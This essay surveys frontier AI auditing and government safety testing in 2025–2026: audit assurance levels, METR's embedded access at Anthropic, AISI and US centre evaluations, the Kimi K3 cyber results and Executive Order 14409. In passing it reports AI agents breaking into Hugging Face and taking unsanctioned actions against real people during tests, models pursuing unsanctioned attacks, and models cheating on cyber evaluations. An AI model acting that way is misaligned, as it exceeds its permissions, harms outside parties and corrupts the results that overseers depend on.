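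Higher levels also cover more than the individual model. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit can assess one system correctly and still give a wrong picture of the company. For example, the public chatbot may be well controlled while staff use an internal version with wider permissions. A developer may connect a model to new tools a week after the audit. Components that are safe separately may be dangerous in combination, and even if a product is well defended, thieves may be able to copy the underlying model from a poorly defended server.

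AAL-1 was achievable when the paper appeared, at a very rough cost of $300,000 to $600,000. Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to become practical by mid-2026 and cost $1 million or more. The top two levels still need research and would cost several million dollars a year, and AAL-4 would be possible in late 2027 at the earliest. Even the highest of these costs is small for a leading developer. Secrecy and the shortage of qualified auditors look like bigger obstacles than money.

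The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In December 2025, practice was mostly below that minimum. Most evaluators had no more access than an ordinary user. They assessed single models at one point in time and gave little attention to how the company made its decisions. System cards sometimes left out the evaluators' names or methods, and participation was voluntary.

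One of the few exceptions was METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which Brundage and colleagues count among the first AAL-1 audits. Anthropic had argued that the risk of sabotage by two of its models was very low but not negligible, and it gave METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts of its report. METR still had to assume Anthropic was answering many of its questions in good faith.

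Several of the paper's many co-authors work for organisations that evaluate models, including METR, and these organisations stand to gain if audits become normal. The scale is still useful because it requires auditors to state what they have not checked, but it does not settle how much testing is enough. A developer and its critics could agree that an audit reached AAL-2 and still disagree about whether the remaining risk was tolerable.

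### How much outside testers could see

A comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, gives a baseline for November 2025. Much of the comparison is based on the companies' own survey answers.

| Developer and model | Deepest access for outsiders | Longest access before release | Who controlled publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Early versions, through an ordinary programming interface | Not given | Evaluators, after company review and possible redaction |
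| OpenAI, GPT-5 | A version without refusal training or filters | Two to three weeks | OpenAI, for work done before release |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Black-box access with safety filters off | Three to five weeks | Google DeepMind, whose staff wrote the reports |
| xAI, Grok 4 | A version without refusal training or filters | More than five weeks | Evaluators, after company review or possible redaction |
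| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | A version without refusal training or filters | Not given | Evaluators, freely after release |

For Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba the institute recorded no outside testing at all.

Giving evaluators long and deep access did not make their tests easy to trust. xAI gave the longest and deepest access but did not name its evaluators, so outsiders could not judge their competence or their ties to the company. Google DeepMind did not name its evaluators either, and it paid them. OpenAI named nine groups, including METR, SecureBio and two government institutes, but they finished testing GPT-5 only after the company had deployed it widely among its own staff. Their findings could influence the public launch but came too late to prevent any harm from that internal use.

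Outside testing changed during 2026, at least at some companies. SecureBio tested the non-refusing version of Astra, and METR evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September. But both tests still followed the old pattern, in which a developer hands over a nearly finished model and the evaluator sees little of the company.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that the industry should slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up. His reasons were that AI was increasingly speeding up its own development and that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face during a test, an incident that METR investigated. He proposed that, as a first step, each frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether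 the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess both its training process and its finished models. Anthropic committed to this immediately, whatever its competitors did.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, described the access as permanent, but the pledge is voluntary, so Anthropic can end the access whenever it wishes. Within days, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also publicly supported embedding evaluators. Anthropic and other companies then promised in a White House accord to work with external auditors or evaluators.

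The first team arrived a month later. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated 15 October, announced that the company had begun giving METR this access. It added that SecureBio and Accenture were also working as evaluators and that Anthropic was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the METR team has six people. They have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

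An auditor's freedom to publish matters as much as its access. Anthropic gave up any right to veto METR's assessments, according to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). It can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how it designs its models. METR can then describe the redactions publicly and say whether it finds them justified.

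METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an early example of high access, followed three weeks later and examined how much AI was speeding up research inside the company. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. For this assessment it could redact anything non-public, a much broader right than the one announced for the embedded team, which covers only narrow categories.

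METR disclosed all this and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, which is far better than silent editing. Readers still have to take the central judgement largely on trust, which is harder because much of the hidden evidence was open to several interpretations. An auditor with deeper access learns more, but the public can become more dependent on the auditor's word.

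On the scale in *Frontier AI Auditing*, METR's role at Anthropic goes beyond AAL-1 and includes much of the inside access that AAL-2 calls for. AAL-3 would require more, including authority to examine any system or decision, an engagement lasting years, and payment from someone other than the company.

### Can an auditor be independent of the company that admits it?

Four days after Fortune reported the pledge, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, is too close to the people it would be checking, and has no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic cannot revoke. To show this closeness, Gyges quoted METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges suggested that an accountant with comparable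 ties to a client would probably have to withdraw.

The point about authority is the most damaging because it undercuts Amodei's comparison with banking. Supervisors inside a large bank work for a regulator that can penalise it, and the bank can't make them leave. METR's team can look and publish, but it can't delay a release, and its access depends on an invitation. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questioned whether the industry should police itself, noting that Amodei's company was winning the race it proposed to slow and was preparing to go public.

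METR's record partly answers the concern that auditors will go easy on a developer to keep their access. An organisation afraid of losing access would be unlikely to announce that Anthropic may have crossed a threshold, or that Anthropic had hidden most of the best evidence. Expelling auditors after promising to admit them would also hurt Anthropic, because it would suggest that they had found something. Auditors and developers are close partly because few people can assess a frontier model competently, and many of those people have worked with or alongside its developers. An auditor from outside the field would be more independent but also easier to fool.

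These replies concern the auditor's honesty, but a developer can still choose among honest auditors. Suppose five competent auditors would put the chance of a serious safeguard failure at 2%, 3%, 4%, 5% and 6%, and a developer has promised not to release a model if the chance is above 3%. Three of the five would advise against release. A developer that knows their earlier work can hire the one whose estimate would be 2% and get a sincere verdict in its favour.

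Payment adds pressure in the same direction. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, whose collapses show what can happen when auditors get most of their revenue from a few large clients. But an auditor that takes no money from developers can still depend on them for access to what it audits.

An open letter published six days after Fortune's report proposes conditions for making embedding credible. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) has more than 100 signatories, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and staff of several evaluators. The letter says developers should not own or govern the evaluator, do other significant business with it or make its reward depend on its findings. They should also admit several organisations and let them publish their disagreements. Evaluators should be able to speak directly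 to the board, have the same access as highly privileged employees, and be protected from retaliation, including through funding that continues after an unwelcome finding. Redactions should be temporary and made only to protect a few critical interests, such as security and intellectual property.

Anthropic meets some of these conditions. It has admitted more than one organisation and given METR broad access, and its own criteria rule out evaluators that hold its shares or depend on it financially. The ban on other significant business would be hard for a large consultancy such as Accenture to meet, because it could sell other services to the developers it evaluates. The heavy redactions in November are harder to judge. The letter allows companies to protect intellectual property, and a developer could describe much of what it knows about automating research as intellectual property.

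Independence also can't compensate for weak methods. EconoTimes reported that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, made this point about Anthropic's arrangement, saying that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) likewise found open questions about the state of the science and the independence of evaluators.

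In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) now proposes legislation that would cover risk assessment, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators, along with limits on the speed of AI development. A legal duty to admit auditors could stop a company from shutting them out after a bad report, but the company could still pick a lenient auditor unless somebody else made or approved the choice. The EU's Code of Practice partly addresses this by setting criteria for who qualifies as an independent evaluator. Brundage and colleagues would go further by creating a body to oversee auditors, modelled on the one that oversees the accountants of American listed companies. The government would approve its standards, and it could revoke the accreditation of a careless or overly deferential auditor.

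## What can government AI safety institutes decide?

Britain's AISI and its American counterpart test models before release under voluntary agreements, so a developer can refuse to let them test its model. Neither institute can delay a launch, and a developer may ignore an institute's view that it hasn't tested a model enough. But a developer can't choose a government institute for its lenient opinions, as it might choose an auditor.

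The American centre has had three names. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the standards agency NIST, and made its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI); "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News.

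### From the agreement to the report

In May 2026 the American centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI continued under updated memoranda of understanding. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says the agreements let the government evaluate models before and after public release. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and some of the work can happen in classified settings. When the agreements were announced, the centre had already completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

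AISI has similar partnerships. It signed a research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and announced a collaboration with Microsoft the same day the Americans did. AISI describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary.

Under these agreements the institutes often see more than an ordinary user. Developers frequently give the American centre models with reduced safeguards, or none. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests for cyberattack skills with some safety filters off and open internet access, to find out what a model could do for an attacker. Testing under these conditions is risky. In the incident the report describes, which came to light in August 2026, AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine AISI test.

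AISI designs its tests by working backwards from a harm to the abilities an attacker would need. If the concern is an attack by a beginner, testers may take prompts from recorded sessions with real beginners. They compare the model's scores with those of people or other models. AISI also keeps the tasks it uses for elicitation separate from the ones it scores, because using the same tasks for both would exaggerate the model's ability.

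The institute then gives the developer its findings, which may include specific attacks that got past the safeguards. Under the first American agreements, NIST planned to work closely with the British institute to offer feedback on "potential safety improvements". The 2026 agreements are meant to lead to "voluntary product improvements", so the developer decides what to fix.

In 2024 AISI hoped eventually to define in advance which test results would mean a model had crossed a capability threshold, which would have come close to setting an official pass mark. But when the two institutes jointly published an evaluation of a Chinese model in July 2026, they mainly compared the model with others.

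### What the institutes concluded about Kimi K3

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights, the files that let anyone run the model, by 27 July. AISI and CAISI reported their results between those dates in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

They used two tests. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, presents 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. It measures how far a model gets towards exploiting each one, from triggering a crash to running code of its own choosing. The other, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

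| Result | Kimi K3 | Strongest models tested |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws on which the model ran code of its own choosing | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Attempts that completed the network attack | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model in June. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 was well behind the leading models but could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had told it to and given it a way in. They cautioned that the simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and that they had run only some of their cyber tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model.

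They did not judge whether Moonshot had tested enough or should publish the weights. Without a pass mark, readers can draw opposite conclusions from the same numbers. A supporter of the release could point to the gap between Kimi K3 and its American rivals. Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China, instead quoted the finding on safeguards in a letter to the commerce secretary and asked how the department would prevent cyber incidents.

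The single complete attack also shows how much a test's result can depend on the number of attempts. If a model has a one-in-ten chance of completing the attack, all ten attempts will fail about 35% of the time (0.9^10), so the institutes could easily have recorded no completed attacks by the same model. AISI has since released a tool, optstop, that keeps a test running until the estimate is precise or stable enough. That saves computing power, but someone still has to decide how much precision is enough and what success rate is too dangerous.

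### No power to demand or delay

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the American centre's tasks as making voluntary agreements with developers, leading unclassified evaluations and helping industry write voluntary standards. It lists no power to obtain a model from an unwilling developer, delay a release or rule that testing was inadequate. Executive Order 14409 provides separately for classified benchmarks. The centre is also supposed to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

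AISI's legal powers are no stronger. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026) listed ten gaps in Britain's approach to AI safety, including the lack of statutory powers to access models and to stop them. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, has the legal power to evaluate models itself.

Either institute could still announce that a developer had tested too little. The developer would have to respond to its customers, its critics and perhaps its own staff, and that pressure could change its plans. But the developer could also release the model the next day. On the measure of binding force used here, the institutes' findings rank low on obligation, delegation and sanction, however precise their measurements are.

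### Claude Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model with advanced cybersecurity skills, to approved organisations on 1 September 2026. The Financial Times then reported that AISI had been unable to test it before the release. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the newspaper also said that this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch, and that comparable American organisations did get access. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, noted concern in Whitehall and inside AISI.

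Anthropic did not explain its decision publicly. British officials reportedly feared that American AI companies were becoming protectionist and aligning themselves with the Trump administration. That fear had some basis, because in June the US government had temporarily restricted exports of two earlier Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, cutting off foreign users. The restrictions may well have made Anthropic hesitant to send a stronger model abroad, but this is a guess.

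The British government avoided criticising Anthropic. A Cabinet Office spokesperson told ITPro (*Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*) that AISI still worked closely with the company and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week. Anthropic's reported decision to withhold access may therefore have been an isolated one that other developers had no plans to copy.

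Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, said any British AI strategy that relied on AISI for more than another two years was "unserious", and argued that the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, wanted governments to make independent testing mandatory, because an institute that relies on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth". Miles Brundage, lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, called the decision a "worrying precedent" and noted that AISI has more capacity overall than the American centre. If he is right, a test by the American centre alone is a poor substitute for one by both.

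In April, AISI had tested an earlier model, Mythos Preview, and found that it was the first to complete the 32-step network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Without access to Mythos 5.1, AISI could not repeat the test before customers began using the model. Anthropic shared Mythos 5.1 with American testers but not British ones, choosing between governments much as a developer can choose between auditors.

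An institute that depends on goodwill has a reason to soften its criticism. AISI does not appear to have done so from September on. Later that month it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. In October it explained why Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned attack during AISI's testing.

Britain could make testing compulsory, and in October its government tabled a clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), the clause would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. But on 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests of advanced models. He reasoned that frontier development is concentrated in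 the United States and China, so Britain could lose access to technology developed abroad if it legislated alone (*Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, Business Quarter, 2026).

These positions are compatible, because a government can reserve a power to inspect models without requiring a test of every one. Reynolds's worry is realistic, since a developer can do without British customers more easily than Britain can do without the leading models. But Britain had no such law in force when it missed the chance to test Mythos 5.1, so relying on consent did not secure access either.

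### Who the American centre answers to

Since the institutes can't compel developers, they depend heavily on their reputation as experts. Outsiders will trust a tester's finding that a model is safe only if they believe the tester would have reported just as freely that it was unsafe. A tester can lose that trust if people suspect that someone with an interest in the outcome reviews the results first, even if no results are changed.

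In November 2026 the Associated Press, citing two anonymous former government officials, reported that officials at CAISSI had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the administration might politicise decisions about cybersecurity and biological weapons, or that the centre's findings might be altered or muted to suit the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

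The White House did not answer the agency's specific questions about CAISSI. In a statement, it said that Trump had formally established a "Super Intelligence Force", had commissioned his science advisers to report on risks and would ensure continued American leadership, but it did not say who can change or withhold a test result.

Earlier, in October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a story by The Information, a news site, that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to the president's science policy director, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department showed that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration makes decisions on AI. That is a reasonable aim for an advisory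 body, because its warnings can't inform a decision that has already been made.

The centre was never independent of the government of the day. It belongs to a department run by a political appointee, and the 2026 agreements with developers reflect that appointee's directives. Its distance from the people who set AI policy did change, after months of upheaval. In April the administration dismissed a new director, Collin Burns, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since.

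The centre's freedom to publish matters more than where it sits in government. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarised a Wall Street Journal report that administration officials had told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while they implemented Trump's latest executive order on AI. In his letter, Khanna also cited reports that the centre had taken down documents about its testing agreements, and he asked the department to justify the removal.

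The centre still publishes some of its work, although the Associated Press described it as having stopped publishing its research. NIST has invited comments until 22 February 2027 on the centre's draft guide to uplift studies, and the centre has issued advice on preparing for incidents during training and testing. This guidance may help other testers do better work. But if the centre doesn't publish its results on particular models, only the developer and officials know whether the centre's findings conflict with the developer's.

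### Would two institutes reach the same result?

Government testers coordinate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members have concentrated on shared methods. In a joint exercise published in July 2025, they worked on how to test AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats. AISI presented the exercise as a way to advance testing methods, so it was not a ruling on whether any particular model was safe to release. The network published a list of key practices and open questions in early 2026, followed by guidance that July.

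Institutes that agree on good practice can still get different results. AISI has found that raising the limit on how much computing an agent may use changes both the agent's measured ability and the apparent pace of progress. Suppose a model can complete a simulated attack only after processing 60 million tokens, the small chunks of text that models read and write. An institute that stops at 50 million will record a failure, while one that allows 100 million, the limit in the Kimi K3 test, will record a success. If the threshold were "completes the attack", the two institutes would disagree about whether the model had crossed it, even though both had reported honestly.

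Cheating causes a similar problem. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. One institute might throw out a solution that a model reached through a loophole, while another might count it because real attackers use loopholes too.

The British and American institutes have tested several models together, including Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024. This lets them settle differences before they publish, so the joint Kimi K3 results can't show how closely two institutes would agree if each tested the model alone.

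### The Finnish and Norwegian proposal

On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway published an appeal for international oversight, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). According to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026), its supporters included the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission. The appeal asks companies to adopt safety protocols with mandatory testing before deployment and to give qualified independent evaluators enough access. It asks governments to coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents.

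The proposal for a new body is more tentative. UN member states would "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold. A body that set testing standards would be an interpreter. Verification would go further by checking whether developers had met those standards. Calling a meeting of states would not settle whether a model could be released.

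There is currently no binding international duty for such a body to interpret. The appeal uses "mandatory" in a request to companies about their own protocols, and it names no penalty and no authority that could block a release. States would have to negotiate those powers. The United States and China, where most frontier developers are based, were not among the first signatories, and neither was Britain, though other leaders could still sign. *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that governments and leading AI companies meeting in Paris in November also pledged to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and share warnings about serious incidents. Such a pledge can widen support for testing, but an international body could overrule a developer's interpretation only if the states with power over that developer agreed to enforce the body's decisions.

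## Does US federal review before release set a standard?

The United States has legal power over most of the leading developers. In June 2026, President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), set up a federal review of their models before release. The review is officially voluntary and covers only the risk of cyberattacks.

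### What the order sets up

Section 3 of the order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to create a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber abilities of AI models. The process also sets the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, makes that decision. The director must consult CISA, the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser, among others, but doesn't need their consent.

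The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is developing is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can help choose those partners. The aim is to let operators of critical infrastructure, for example, strengthen their defences before attackers get the same tools.

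The 30 days run before the partners get the model, so the public may wait longer than that. If a developer gives the government a model on 1 March, the government uses the full 30 days, and the partners then have the model to themselves for three weeks, the public gets it on 21 April. The law firm Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* notes that the government originally proposed 90 days.

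The order's maximum of 30 days is about 21 working days, close to the period in the EU's Code of Practice. But the order sets no minimum, and it doesn't require the government to finish testing before the developer goes ahead.

The NSA must assess models whether or not their developers agree, and in that sense developers cannot opt out of its benchmarking, as the military news site Breaking Defense (2026) pointed out. But section 3 does not require developers to hand over unreleased models, so the NSA might have to wait and test the public version. The section ends by ruling out its use to create any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

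The order therefore defines which models the government wants to see early, but not what counts as adequate testing. It doesn't specify which tests developers should run, how much elicitation they should attempt or what safeguards a covered model needs before release. A developer could give the government its 30 days, hear that the model is extremely good at hacking, and release it anyway without breaching the order.

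The gap is wider for other dangers, because the threshold is based only on cyber ability. A model that could help design a new pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not be covered. OpenAI and Anthropic set thresholds for biological weapons and automated AI research, but the order does not.

### A framework that few people have read

The agencies finished the framework around the 1 August deadline. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that it was final and that the administration would discuss it with industry the next day, but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose who had seen the document or when companies would start using it.

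OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft were among the companies that reviewed the framework with officials. Open-source developers were largely absent from the preview, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). By September, a coalition of left and right was asking the White House to publish the framework. It had not done so when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that month. On 13 October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article for the legal site Lawfare, still described the framework as unreleased.

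The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. Despite the agreement, the Office of the National Cyber Director declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

There is a good case for keeping the tests secret. Published tasks would show attackers what the NSA knows how to look for, and developers could train their models to do well or badly on them. The order accordingly calls for a classified benchmarking process, but it doesn't call for the framework to be classified. Developers could learn how to submit a model, who picks the trusted partners and how to dispute a result without seeing the test questions.

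A secret standard is hard to contest, even for the company it affects. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) warns that developers may not know beforehand whether their models meet the threshold. It adds that the criteria will not go through the usual US procedure, in which an agency publishes a draft rule and takes public comments. The order lets agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate" and gives nobody a right to enforce its terms in court.

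Suppose the secret threshold is 15 working exploits on a set of 41 software flaws. A developer's own tests produce 12, but the NSA gives the model more computing power and gets 18. If the test were public, the developer could argue that few attackers would use that much computing power, and an independent expert could argue that a threshold of 15 was too lenient. Under a classified test, the developer may learn only that its model is covered, and the expert may never learn that the results differed.

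Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. If a classified benchmark had a flaw like the one OpenAI's staff found in a biology test, only people with security clearances could notice it. *Trump signs executive order for AI testing prior to frontier* quotes a critic of the order who objected that most laboratory staff have no clearance, although they have a right to know how the system works.

Companies that have read the framework can plan their launches around it, while their smaller rivals have to guess at its contents. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, Nolan (2026) reported critics' warning that Washington may be quietly deciding who gets a head start. Foreign governments also have to guess, and Conner asks whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with them. If it does, that might explain why Anthropic reportedly withheld Mythos 5.1 from Britain's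 AISI.

### Is it licensing in practice?

In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Conner, who runs technology policy at the left-leaning think tank, argues that the government's actions together amount to licensing. He concedes that no single step creates a licence, but says that the combined steps determine what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it.

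His evidence comes mostly from June. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, described the measure as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable 5, but the measure ended all public access to both models.

Two weeks later OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 as a limited preview. The company said it had shown the government its plans and the model's capabilities before the launch. At the government's request, it started with a small group of trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this bad news and said the company had been planning an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release. The request had delayed OpenAI by 12 days.

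OpenAI's wording leaves some doubt about who chose the partners. The company said it had told the government which partners were participating, but the business news site PYMNTS described them as approved by the administration.

Others share Conner's reading. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, described the order as an involuntary preapproval system and took the treatment of Anthropic and OpenAI as confirmation. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, argued that GPT-5.6 settled whether the government had singled out Anthropic or was adopting an industry-wide policy.

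| What a licensing system would have | In the order | In June and July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A duty to apply before release | None | OpenAI showed the government its plans and the model's capabilities |
| Official approval | Ruled out as a requirement | The administration cleared GPT-5.6 for broad release |
| A penalty for going ahead without it | None | Export controls took two Anthropic models off the market |
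| Criteria an applicant can read | Classified for cyber ability | No public criteria |

Federal review looks much more like licensing in practice than in the order's text. The export controls probably didn't violate the order legally, though Conner calls them a stark contradiction of it. The order's ban on mandatory licensing limits only what officials may do under section 3, and section 5 preserves the powers agencies already have from Congress. The Commerce Department used one of those powers, so the ban doesn't protect developers from the export controls.

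Just Security, a law and policy site, argued that the administration could not lawfully have required a permit without statutory authority, and that the courts would quickly have blocked the attempt. But judges can't strike down a request that a company has accepted. OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic, and it had other reasons to stay on good terms with Washington. Fenwick notes that the federal government is a significant customer for many of these companies.

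One part of Conner's case is weakened because both episodes happened before the framework existed. They show how the administration used its leverage that summer, but little about how the finished framework operates. American testers reportedly had access to Mythos 5.1 before its release in September, but the developer could have given that access willingly or out of fear. The best evidence against Conner would be a developer that turned down a request, released its model and suffered no consequences.

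On the evidence so far, Conner is right that the government held an effective veto over two companies' releases. The process may not even amount to "licensing", because an applicant for a licence can normally find out what it has to prove. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* described case-by-case interventions without clear rules. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called it an "almost vibes-based system" for deciding what gets approved. Another developer could learn from the GPT-5.6 case that officials were open to persuasion, but not how many tests or which safeguards it would take to persuade them again.

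Conner accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that another administration might have acted similarly over Mythos. He wants Congress to make that power explicit and temporary, with mandatory disclosure and court review. He worries about favouritism. He suggests that without public rules, officials could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out its Democratic counterpart, and nobody outside would know.

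### Separating the judge from the rule-maker

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, has proposed two changes that would keep the order's structure. Its paper *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the threshold and decides whether a model has crossed it. Without an outside check, nobody with the relevant expertise can catch an error.

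Its remedy is to use federally funded research and development centers, which are private or university-run laboratories that work under long-term government contracts. Examples include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. The Defense Department would designate qualified centers as third-party assessors, and federal agencies would still make the final decision. The government already uses a similar arrangement to authorise cloud computing services. The extra step would take time and money, but the centers already have secure facilities, technical staff and contracts with the department.

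These centers would avoid the main weakness of private auditors, since they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. However, the NSA is part of the Defense Department, so a center would be checking the work of its own sponsor. Such a check would still be better than none, particularly for technical mistakes, which a second team of experts can find even if it is reluctant to criticize the sponsor. It would help less if a threshold had been badly chosen for political reasons.

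Under the second proposal, NIST would consult the NSA and CISA and publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does, so that a hospital network or an electricity company could see whether it qualified. Publishing the criteria would make the scenario in Conner's election example much harder to carry out unnoticed. NIST may not be fully insulated from politics, since staff at its AI testing centre now informally report to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). However, published criteria are easy to check regardless of who writes them.

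Neither proposal would extend the review beyond cyber ability or specify how much testing a developer needs to do. The assessors would give a second opinion on whether a model was covered, and would still use classified tests.

### The accord of 29 September

The administration's other initiative covers more dangers and has even less legal force. On 29 September 2026, Trump and AI company leaders signed a two-page document at the White House. News reports use two names for it, the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" and the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

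The document has seven signatures, Trump's and six company leaders', although Trump spoke of a large group of signatories. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the six leaders as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI. Microsoft, which had reviewed the August framework, is not a signatory.

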